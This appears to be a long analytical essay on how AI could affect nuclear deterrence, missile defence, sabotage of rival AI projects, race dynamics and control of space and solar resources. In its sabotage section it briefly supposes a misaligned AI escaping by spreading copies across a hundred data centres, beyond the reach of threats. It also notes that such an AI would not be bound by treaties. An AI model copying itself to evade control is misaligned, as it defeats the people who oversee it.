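*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that deterrence has survived because defeating it is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track a rival's submarines, very accurate missiles to destroy them, and tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors to stop any of the rival's missiles that survived. The rival could build more weapons, but would pay the old prices for them.

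He also thinks that greater accuracy would weaken the taboo against nuclear weapons. Accurate missiles can carry much smaller warheads, so an attack on another country's arsenal might kill tens of thousands of people, whereas a similar attack during the Cold War would have killed millions.

The argument depends on how much cheaper AI makes interceptors. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, so a tenfold saving on the interceptor would only make their prices equal. To give the defence a clear advantage, he assumes the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000.

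His evidence for the tenfold saving is also incomplete. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent went on production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require much cheaper production. Pimpale expects some of this, since a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Cheap robots might eventually provide the rest of the saving, though he does not rely on them.

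### Ten missiles, 7,600 interceptors

Orbiting interceptors would be among the most expensive parts of such a plan. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) traces today's proposals back to Brilliant Pebbles, an American programme of the 1980s and early 1990s that envisaged small satellites able to detect and hit missiles by themselves.

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. If two minutes remain after the launch is confirmed, an interceptor must average about 4 km a second to reach a missile 500 km away. Satellites in low orbit cannot stay above one place, so at any given time most of them are over other parts of the Earth.

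Suppose the interceptors are spread evenly over an imaginary sphere 500 km above the ground. Its radius, R, is about 6,880 km, measured from the centre of the Earth. Each interceptor can reach targets within r = 500 km, which is roughly a circle with an area of πr². The whole sphere has an area of 4πR². The share of interceptors within range of any given missile is therefore:

πr² / 4πR² = r² / 4R² ≈ 1/760

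Stopping ten missiles launched together from the same area would require ten interceptors within range at the same moment, which means having about 7,600 in orbit if every shot hits. The table shows how this number changes with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|
| Ten missiles, one shot at each, 500 km reach | 7,600 |
| The same, with three shots at each missile | 23,000 |
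| The same as the first row, with a reach of 250 km | 30,000 |
| The same as the first row, with a reach of 1,000 km | 1,900 |
| A hundred missiles, one shot at each, 500 km reach | 76,000 |

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, reached a very similar number using a more detailed method. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO estimated the cost of a system with 7,800 orbiting interceptors that could engage only ten missiles at once. The whole defence would cost $1.191 trillion over 20 years. ISS Tracker's *Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion price tag for Golden Dome* reports that the orbiting interceptors alone would account for about $743 billion. That is $95 million for each interceptor, including replacements, or $74 billion for each of the ten missiles.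 Even if the interceptors cost a hundredth as much, they would still cost $740 million per missile.

CBO called its design "one illustrative approach", so the government may build something different, as PBS News' *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) notes. But any country with more than ten missiles could overwhelm CBO's design. Space4Peace's *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, an article on a campaign site, puts China's arsenal at about 400 intercontinental missiles and Russia's at 326. These would not all launch from one place, so different interceptors could engage some of them, but either country could launch far more than ten from neighbouring silos.

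A 2003 study by the American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, found that a bare-minimum system would need at least 1,600 interceptors, while officials at the Missile Defense Agency were talking about 300 to 600 (Carnegie Endowment, 2003). Space4Peace explains that the 1,600 were for stopping a single missile. At that rate, stopping ten would take 16,000, about twice as many as the simple calculation gives. One reason for a higher number is that 760 satellites put one interceptor within range only on average. If their positions were random, none would be within range 37 per cent of the time.

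The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) considers attacks by one or ten North Korean missiles and leaves out the larger and more sophisticated Russian and Chinese forces. It concludes that American defences have little ability to stop even these attacks, and that this will probably remain true for 15 years. It also explains that a shield gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, because one warhead could kill a million people in a large city. If each interceptor had an 80 per cent chance of hitting, firing one at each of ten missiles would stop them all only 11 per cent of the time. Firing three at each would raise that to 92 per cent.

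Choosing orbits to suit the target would help against a small country. North Korea lies about 40 degrees north of the equator, and satellites in orbits tilted 45 degrees to the equator would be about twice as dense there as in an even spread, so roughly half as many would be needed. But those satellites would never pass over northern Russia, and no choice of orbits can concentrate interceptors above a submarine whose position is unknown.

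Faster interceptors help less than they appear to in the table. Doubling their reach cuts the number needed to a quarter, but a rocket's mass rises exponentially with the speed it must gain. With ordinary solid fuel and the same payload, a rocket that reaches 8 km a second is nearly four times as heavy as one that reaches 4 km a second. A quarter as many interceptors would therefore weigh almost as much in total. In *Golden Dome's Space-Based Missile Defense Has a Physics Problem*, the newsletter defensehub criticises a proposal for satellites of only 40 to 80 kg on these grounds. It puts the realistic mass at several thousand kilograms, and at nearly 20,000 kg in some scenarios.

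Supporters of the idea put more hope in cheap launch, but mass production would save more. Launches have become much cheaper since the 1980s. At $4,000 a kilogram, launching a one-tonne interceptor costs $4 million, a small part of CBO's $95 million even if the interceptor needs several replacements. Science News' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ plan has a major obstacle* quotes one supporter who believes the United States is "a lot closer than people recognize", and notes that the Missile Defense Agency disputes the physicists' claims.

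Attacking warheads later, during the 20 to 30 minutes they coast through space, would also reduce the number of interceptors needed, because each one would have time to travel much further. But a missile can release decoys, and in a vacuum a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Trying to hit every object would greatly increase the number of interceptors again (Defense One, 2026). AI might learn to recognise decoys, but it would need good data about them, and the other side would have a strong reason to falsify it.

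Pimpale's plan is more plausible if the interceptors only have to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. Defending against a single Russian submarine with 16 missiles would take about 12,000 interceptors, with one shot at each missile. They would cost $1.2 trillion at CBO's prices. With Pimpale's tenfold saving, they would cost $120 billion, which the United States could afford. But the first strike would have to succeed almost completely. A missile shield also would not stop Poseidon, the long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia is developing, or a bomb smuggled into a port.

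### Nuclear explosions in orbit

A country that could not get its missiles through a shield might destroy the shield instead. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 km above the Pacific Ocean in a test called Starfish Prime. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and over the following months this radiation damaged or destroyed at least six of the few satellites then in orbit. A similar explosion today could harm thousands of satellites, whoever owned them. Those nearby might fail at once, and others after many passes through the radiation.

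Detonating a nuclear warhead in space to disable the interceptors is much easier than hitting a city on another continent. The missile only has to climb a few hundred kilometres, so a short-range one would do, and it does not have to hit a particular satellite. Better-protected electronics would help the interceptors survive, but would make them heavier and more expensive. The attacker, its allies and neutral countries would lose satellites too. A state with thousands of satellites would therefore hesitate, but one that had few and was about to lose its independence might not.

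### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals could try to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, rather than rely on their weapons surviving one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another by threatening to disable any AI project aimed at world domination. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

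Their reasoning is that a rival's superintelligence would be a threat whatever happened. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. If the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Governments would therefore act before the project was finished, and could choose from a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spy on the developer's staff, offices and communications.
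2. Secretly steal models, spoil training or make chips fail more often.
3. Openly attack data centres or their power supply with software.
4. Bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. Widen the conflict, for example by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already close to this situation, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. To prevent sabotage from turning into war, they recommend that governments explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

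The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because of timing. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable explosion, but sabotage has to come before the danger is real, when perhaps nobody knows how close the rival is. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less. A developer could also expand in small steps, none of them large enough to justify an attack.

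One reply is that a threat can work without a clear red line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Nobody knows exactly what would make a NATO member shoot one down, but the risk probably makes Russia more cautious. Small acts of sabotage could also show where the limits are before anyone considers missiles.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the proposal into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a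 world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance of the whole chain, which makes it unlikely even though he considers each step more likely than not. These probabilities are his personal judgements.

A six-month delay would be enough to wipe out a lead as small as today's. To prevent a singleton permanently, rivals would have to repeat the sabotage or use the delay to negotiate an agreement. They would also have to act before the AI escaped, because threatening to bomb one data centre would do little to deter an AI with copies in a hundred others. The most extreme measure Delaney considers is a nuclear explosion high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across much of the country and set AI back by years. Any state that did this would risk the nuclear war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

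Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that governments would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop its AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and the paper finds it hard to imagine China or the United States launching such an attack over research that looks harmless. But it adds that this could change if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, and notes that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

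Brundage thinks the usual reasons for doubting that a pre-emptive war would happen are weaker with AI. The superpowers took years to develop the habits and channels of communication that made the Cold War fairly stable, whereas AI might change the balance of power within months. A government that believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might attack on incomplete evidence. Sabotage could therefore fail either because governments do too little to stop a singleton or because they start a war over one that was never going to form.

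The proposal's security requirements also conflict. Sabotage is easiest when foreign agents can get into an AI company's computers, but Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and criminals, who could exploit any weakness left open for Chinese spies. Delaney accepts that anyone who prefers sabotage to an American race might not want companies to adopt the highest level of security.

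*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) offers an alternative that depends less on threats. The United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, partly by preparing to counter any AI-enabled weapons its opponents developed, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Protecting second-strike forces fits this approach well and is less likely to start a war than attacking data centres, but it would do less to stop a misaligned AI from emerging.

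### Racing or pausing

States might also hold back out of self-interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices, to work out when they would. Two states each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause in order to make it safe. Racing improves a state's chance of getting there first, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of the AI. The choice depends on four quantities:

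- C, the cost of losing control, which both states suffer.
- W, the winner's advantage. A safe winner receives 1 and a safe loser receives 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- Δ, the size of the leader's advantage in ability.
- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a slight advantage almost guarantees victory.

If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

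C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here s, the chance that a racing winner keeps control, is 0.85. L is the state's chance of losing if both pause. B is (1 − s)/σ and measures how much racing improves the odds. If its rival races, the state needs a larger C to pause, because by pausing it risks being overtaken.

These conditions produce four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each state pauses only if it is sure the other will. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader is far enough ahead to pause safely, but the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The table applies the model's formulas to two equally capable states, so Subversion cannot arise.

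| Conditions | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

When the winner takes everything, the loser receives 0 if the AI is controlled, and both states receive −C if it is not. A government that regards defeat as no better than extinction has a C of 0 and races in every row. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expresses this attitude. A government that thinks extinction is vastly worse than living under a foreign power has a high C, and may pause even if its rival does not.

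Subversion appears when one state is ahead. If σ is 0.1, W is 1 and the leader would have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both paused, the leader pauses and its rival races when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. A responsible leader would then have to worry most about a desperate rival.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They point to open letters from AI researchers, opinion polls, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, and much of it concerns what researchers and the public think. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he puts W close to 1.

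The distinction between Preemption and Trust matters for diplomacy. Researchers at RAND also applied game theory to the AGI race in 2026, comparing it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. Promises are worthless in that situation unless somebody enforces them. In the Trust world, each side would keep its promise if it could check that the other was doing the same, so inspections alone might be enough.

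The model is seriously limited as a guide to preventing a singleton. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely, collects the winner's reward and can still dominate the loser. The model also has only two players, who each choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make a pause harder to sustain.

Second-strike forces lower W, because a state that loses the race but can still retaliate keeps its independence. It therefore has less to fear from losing and less reason to race. In the table, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 halves the value of C at which equal rivals can agree to pause. W rises again if leaders come to believe, even wrongly, that AI will soon disarm them. Lalwani advises governments to be careful about describing AI as a race to build a wonder weapon, because a rival that believes them may build more nuclear weapons.

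## Would control of space make a lead permanent?

Control of space could help a state or an AI keep a lead it had already won on Earth, but probably could not create one. Almost all of the solar system's energy and raw materials lie beyond Earth, so a leader that held most of them would be very hard to overtake. But nobody can yet mine an asteroid or run a factory on the Moon, and rivals with rockets and nuclear missiles would have many chances to expand into space themselves or fight back.

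### Dolman and the high ground

Everett Dolman, who taught strategy to US Air Force officers, made the best-known case for controlling space in his book *Astropolitik* (2002). He adapted the British geographer Halford Mackinder's 1919 claim that whoever ruled eastern Europe would command the Eurasian "heartland" and, through it, the world. In Dolman's version, whoever controls low Earth orbit controls the space around the planet, which lets them dominate the Earth and so decide humanity's future.

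He argued partly from physics. Every spacecraft that leaves Earth has to climb through the altitudes of low orbit, and a rocket bound for Mars burns most of its fuel getting that far. A power with weapons already in orbit could watch the whole planet and destroy rockets on their way up. Dolman wanted the United States to withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty, take military control of low orbit, and admit only spacecraft whose owners had declared their mission and flight plan. He expected a liberal democracy to use this power for everyone's benefit.

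Bleddyn Bowen, a British scholar of space warfare, replies in *War in Space* (2020) that commanding space does not mean commanding the Earth. He compares orbit to a coastline. Satellites support forces on Earth, much as ships close to shore support an army, and enemy forces there can attack the satellites with missiles, jammers and lasers. The political scientists Raymond Duvall and Jonathan Havercroft take the power of orbital weapons more seriously, but think these weapons would produce an empire, because no other country would be fully sovereign if one state could strike anybody anywhere. History also counts against Mackinder's original saying, since the Soviet Union held both eastern Europe and the heartland for more than forty years without commanding the world.

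Moalem (2026), in *Spacepower without ownership*, points out that most states now fight using space systems they do not control, which gives the owners of those systems leverage over them. Those owners have much less leverage over Russia or China, which have their own satellites and can attack everyone else's.

Control of orbit would also need constant upkeep. In *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor*, Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) criticise the American focus on a surprise attack in space and expect the advantage to go to whoever can keep launching satellites through a long war. If they are right, a leader would control orbit only while it could replace its losses. Dolman's first step, from low orbit to the space around Earth, is therefore fairly plausible, but the next step, to dominating the planet, is not. Achieving what Dolman wanted would make the United States a very strong hegemon,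 but it would become a singleton only if it could also deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons.

### Two billion times as much sunlight

Dolman was mainly interested in space as a place from which to control the Earth. More recent writers are interested in its resources, above all in sunlight. By the time the Sun's light reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, whose radius is R, blocks a disc with an area of πR². The share of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts is therefore:

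πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 / 10,000,000,000

The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much energy as the Earth receives, based on an Earth radius of 6,371 km and a distance of 149.6 million km from the Sun. People use only a tiny fraction of what the Earth receives.

| | Power in terawatts | Compared with human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | 20 | 1 |
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 | 8,700 times |
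| One-thousandth of the Sun's output | 380 billion | 19 billion times |
| All of the Sun's output | 380 trillion | 19 trillion times |

Solar panels would turn only part of this into electricity, but even at 20 per cent, the figures in the last two rows would still be enormous.

Forethought's Tom Davidson, whose growth model suggested that a large enough economy could outgrow all the others, asks whether one country could seize a larger share of these resources than it already had of the world economy. He doesn't try to settle the question. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the solar system, because the others would see what was at stake and claim their own part. The race into space would then leave the balance of power unchanged. The leader might do better if being first brought a large advantage, or if it could convince other countries that they didn't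 need to compete because it would respect their independence.

He is more confident that space could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country is far ahead in technology and produces 90 per cent of world output. Others would normally catch up by copying its technology once its growth slowed. But if it takes 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it is still ahead, copying its technology will no longer be enough, because the others will have too few resources left to match its output.

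This is a good argument about wealth, but a permanent economic lead would not necessarily make the leader a singleton. The countries left with 10 per cent of the Sun's output would have about 220 million times as much energy as reaches the Earth today. They could use it to build many weapons, and the leader would have to be able to defeat all of those weapons.

### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

A more detailed model divides the contest for humanity's future into three stages. In the first, somebody may gain control of the Earth, most likely through superintelligence or machines that can build copies of themselves. If nobody does, the second stage is a contest for the Sun's energy. If several powers end up sharing that, the third is a contest for the galaxy. The model includes a guess that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the second nearly all of the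 rest.

The galaxy matters so little in this estimate because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could probably decide who left the solar system. A spacecraft needs an enormous amount of energy to reach even the nearest star in much less than a century. A power with giant lasers could push its own craft there and interfere with everyone else's. (Whether it could control its settlements after they arrived is a separate problem.)

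In the second stage, the prize is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. A swarm could grow by itself in a loop:

1. Robots mine an asteroid or a small planet.
2. Factories turn the material into solar collectors.
3. The collectors supply energy for more mining.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013) estimated how long robots might take to dismantle Mercury and turn it into solar collectors. They assumed that each batch of material would take five years to become working collectors. Mining would last 31 years and the whole project about 36. Because each new batch of collectors would power more mining, 99 per cent of the mining would happen in the last four years.

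By that figure, the swarm would double in size about every seven months. When it was one-thousandth complete, it would be only ten doublings, or about six years, from the end, even though it would look like a failure. It would already be collecting 2.2 million times as much sunlight as the Earth receives.

The model's claim about first movers is based on the same arithmetic. With a doubling time of seven months, a power that started one year before an otherwise identical rival would always have about three times as many collectors. In one example, a rival notices a $500 million investment four years after it was made. The first swarm has grown eighty-fold by then, so the rival would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. The leader might use its extra energy to destroy the rival's collectors with lasers or projectiles, or it could build closer to the Sun and shade them. At half the distance,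 a quarter of the area catches the same light, so both sides would keep moving inwards until their equipment began to overheat.

The construction time is very uncertain in both directions. Armstrong and Sandberg left out refining the material and building the factories, which makes their estimate too optimistic. But five years is a long time to make a solar panel, especially for very advanced robots. An industry that started with a million tonnes of equipment and doubled every month could process as much material as there is in Mercury in about four years, if it could get rid of the heat. The model's author prefers asteroids to Mercury and guesses 20 to 60 years, but admits this range is subjective.

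### What a head start would be worth

One objection to the model is that one side might win on Earth before anyone needed the Sun's energy in space. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, expect industry in space to outgrow industry on Earth eventually, partly because waste heat will limit growth here. But human energy use would have to grow about seventyfold before its heat warmed the planet as much as the greenhouse gases people have added so far. In Davidson's growth model, if output grew in proportion to energy use, a bloc that started with 60 per cent of world output would have about 98 per cent by then. On those assumptions, space would matter mainly for keeping the dominance that the bloc had already won on Earth.

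The model's author replies that a weaker power might go into space because it was losing on Earth. It could put a far larger share of its economy into the project than the leader did, or start while the leader was busy with the contest at home. This is possible, but the leader could respond by attacking the weaker power's launch sites or starting its own swarm.

Rivals would also probably start at nearly the same time. Anyone able to build self-copying factories in space could build them on Earth too, and would know how far a year's delay would set them back. The leading AI companies are now roughly level, and the best open-weight model is about three months behind. A three-month head start would give the leader only a third more collectors if the swarm doubled every seven months, but eight times as many if it doubled every month. The danger therefore depends heavily on how fast the machines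 could multiply.

The advantage of investing first can be temporary because adversaries adapt, according to a RAND study summarised in New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)*. The study proposed measuring that advantage against what the first mover could have expected if it had waited. A second mover can copy the designs that worked and avoid paying for the ones that failed. Even the $40 billion in the example is less than a quarter of Golden Dome's projected cost, so a major power could afford it, though it might not be able to build and launch the equipment in time.

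The technology is also very immature. The two best-known missions to bring back material from asteroids, Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx, returned less than 130 grams between them. According to Forethought's *Our research*, Parrack and Moorhouse think that even data centres in orbit, a far simpler project, are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030. Those data centres depend on SpaceX's new Starship rocket cutting launch costs from $1,000 or more a kilogram today to about $100, as Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space* explains. Superintelligent AI might speed all of this up enormously, but it would still have to build and test machines far from any repair facilities.

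The first mover might try to hide its work by pretending to run an ordinary mining company and turning its thin collectors edge-on to Earth, which would make them almost invisible. It might also work on asteroids on the far side of the Sun. The model's author gives this secrecy only a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, and then not for long.

Even that may be too high. A collector has to face the Sun, so one that orbits further out than the Earth can never be edge-on to us. Spacecraft elsewhere in the solar system can observe the far side of the Sun, which is hidden from telescopes on Earth. The project would also need many launches, thousands of specialists and a great deal of money before it could supply itself.

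### Shutting rivals out

A leader that could not outpace its rivals might try to stop them from leaving the Earth. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse consider two versions. In a "soft lock-out", the leader occupies scarce places before others can use them, such as the best sites on the Moon or the orbits with nearly constant sunlight. A solar panel in one of those orbits can collect five to seven times as much usable energy as one on the ground. They estimate that this lock-out would add $49–73 billion, or 5 to 7 per cent, to the cost of a rival presence in space worth about $1 trillion. A government would pay the extra amount if it believed its independence was at stake.

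In a hard lock-out, the leader uses force. Interceptors in orbit would destroy other countries' rockets as they climbed, much as Dolman had suggested. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would cost $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years, which the United States could afford.

In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) reject the American plan for a missile shield. But rockets bound for orbit are easier targets than missiles, because their engines burn for about nine minutes rather than three to five. If six minutes of burn remained when an interceptor set off at 4 km a second, it could reach a rocket 1,440 km away. The same rough calculation that gave 7,600 interceptors for ten missiles gives about 900 for ten rockets launched together. Missing a rocket would also matter less at first, because the leader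 would not lose a city and could destroy the new satellite later.

The blockade would still have to last for years, perhaps decades, while the leader built its industry. If machines in space could copy themselves, one well-hidden cargo that got through might be enough to start a rival industry. Other countries could launch many rockets at once, some from ships, which China has used for launches since 2019. They could also jam or hack the interceptors, blind them with lasers, or bomb the leader's launch sites. A nuclear-armed state could explode a warhead in orbit or threaten war on Earth. It would have a strong reason to do so, because interceptors that stopped its rockets might also be able to stop its missiles.

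The leader's own rockets may be its greatest advantage. Once Starship is in regular use, SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, according to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026). The United States could then replace lost interceptors faster than anyone could destroy them, unless its launch sites came under attack. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to shut others out of space but not use them.

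Stone and colleagues give a 5 per cent chance that a first mover in space gains a decisive strategic advantage. They give an 85 per cent chance that it gains a large lead that others could still overcome, and a 10 per cent chance that power in space reflects power on Earth. These figures are personal judgements. In the 85 per cent case, most of the lead comes from faster growth in space, and shutting rivals out adds little.

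### Filling the sky with debris

A cheaper way to close space might be to fill low orbit with fragments. Fin Moorhouse examined this in Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). He calculates a rocket's chance of getting through as:

P = e^(−nσvT)

Here n is the number of dangerous fragments in each cubic metre, σ is the rocket's cross-section, v is the speed at which fragments hit it, and T is the time the rocket spends among them. The product nσvT is the average number of collisions per launch. With a cross-section of 100 m² and a crossing of about eight minutes, today's debris would destroy roughly one rocket in two million. Satellites face a far higher risk because they stay in orbit for years.

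Accidental collisions between satellites could set off a chain reaction, known as Kessler syndrome, in which each crash produces fragments that cause more crashes. Even in Moorhouse's pessimistic case, where the danger is 500,000 times today's, 78 per cent of rockets would get through the debris.

Deliberately releasing millimetre-sized pellets could do much more damage. The table applies his formula to different amounts, assuming that any hit is fatal.

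| Pellets in orbit, tonnes | Average collisions per launch | Launches needed for an even chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 5 | 100 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 15,000 |
| 120,000 | 20 | 340 million |

Moorhouse writes that 6,000 tonnes would cause ten collisions per launch, but his formula gives 60,000 tonnes. He seems to have made a mistake converting kilograms to tonnes. At $1,000 a kilogram, launching 60,000 tonnes would cost $60 billion rather than $6 billion. That is about 30 times the mass of all the satellites and other payloads launched in 2024.

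He concludes that the plan would probably fail anyway, mainly because rockets could carry shields. A thin outer sheet can shatter or vaporise a fast-moving pellet, and a thicker wall behind it absorbs the spray. If a shield stopped 99 per cent of the pellets, a rocket facing ten collisions would get through 90 per cent of the time. The International Space Station has survived for decades with shields of this kind, though it flies below the worst of the debris.

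The launches would also be hard to hide, because other countries would notice hundreds of rockets carrying nothing but pellets. Launching the debris from a base on the Moon would take less energy, but loose material would need careful steering to settle into low orbit, and slowing it in the Earth's atmosphere might take three to six months.

The attacker would also need a self-sufficient base beyond Earth before it began, because the debris would block its own access to space too. It would then have to survive the reaction of every country whose satellites it had destroyed. Moorhouse points out that an attacker strong enough to defeat all those countries on Earth would not need the debris.

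### What the Outer Space Treaty forbids

Many of these plans would be legal, at least in their early stages, though the 1967 Outer Space Treaty sets limits. Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, the Moon and planets, and anywhere else in space. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on them.

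Article II leaves open whether a company may keep what it mines. American law has allowed this since 2015, and dozens of countries have accepted the principle by signing the American-led Artemis Accords, but others think it breaks the ban on appropriation. A country can also keep a place to itself without owning it. *Return to the Moon* (2026) explains that a state keeps jurisdiction over its equipment, can require notice before anyone visits its base, and can expect others to consult it before they do anything that might interfere. These rights matter because, for some purposes, the Moon has fewer than ten good sites, each a few kilometres across. The owner of a Dyson swarm could use the same rights to protect its collectors without claiming any territory.

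Article IV also has gaps. It does not cover conventional weapons in orbit, so a country may legally station the interceptors needed for a blockade there. Using them could still be illegal, because Article I makes space free for all countries to use and the UN Charter forbids most uses of force. Article IV's ban on bases and manoeuvres applies to the Moon and other celestial bodies but not to the empty space between them.

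*The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Davies, Francois and Polanco, 2026) uses an economic model to show why a government might help its own companies acquire the means to fight over resources in space. The stronger its companies would be in such a conflict, the better the terms the government can demand in a treaty that bans fighting.

A leader could also leave the Outer Space Treaty, which takes one year's notice. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned missile defences based in space. This removed a legal obstacle to the interceptors it now wants to build. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us*, say that more recent abrupt withdrawals from long-standing agreements have damaged America's reputation in the world.

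The Outer Space Treaty has no inspectors in orbit and no police, so it depends on governments caring how others will react. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to care, and a misaligned AI would not be a party to the treaty. Rules can do more good while several powers can still enforce them. Moorhouse suggests international inspections of rocket payloads, similar to those for nuclear material. These inspections would be relatively easy because thousands of tonnes of pellets are hard to disguise, and inspectors who found them could warn other governments before the launches began.

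## Could one authority hold together across the solar system and beyond?

One authority could probably govern the solar system, though it would have to let people or machines far from it direct their own battles. A message from Earth would take at least four years to reach another star system, so a government on Earth could not direct the response to a crisis there in time. It could keep control only if its distant agents already shared its goals. Copies of a single AI might be more likely than people to share those goals, but experience could change the copies, and perfect copying would preserve any mistake in the original.

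### What each delay allows

No message travels faster than light. The table shows how long it takes to send a question from Earth to each place and get an answer, and what an authority on Earth could usefully decide for that place.

| Place | Round trip | What Earth could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary orbit | 0.24 seconds | Individual actions, including most decisions to fire |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | Individual actions, except in the last moments of an interception |
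| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | Plans, targets and rules, but not moves within a battle |
| Neptune | About 8 hours | Plans and rules for the coming days or weeks |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 8.5 years | Goals, laws and what to send next |

The range for Mars is wide because its distance from Earth varies between 54.6 and 401 million km, as The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* notes.

Signal delay alone does not prevent people from controlling satellites near Earth. Two satellites in low orbit can approach each other at 15 km a second. If an officer takes ten seconds to read a warning and decide what to do, the satellites come 150 km closer. The signal delay to geostationary orbit would add less than 4 km to that. The number of events can be a bigger problem than their speed. If a thousand objects each needed a decision within the same minute, and each decision took one person a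 minute, the job would need a thousand people.

Military forces would travel between planets much more slowly than orders. With today's rockets, a trip to Mars usually takes seven to ten months, and good launch dates come about every 26 months. If a governor of Mars rebelled just after one of those dates, news of the revolt would reach Earth within 23 minutes, but troops from Earth might not arrive for almost three years.

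### Governors who could rebel

Beyond the Moon, someone on site needs authority to fight. A governor with enough weapons to stop an invasion or a coup might also use them to defy Earth. Rome had this problem with generals such as Julius Caesar, who used the army that had conquered Gaul to take Rome.

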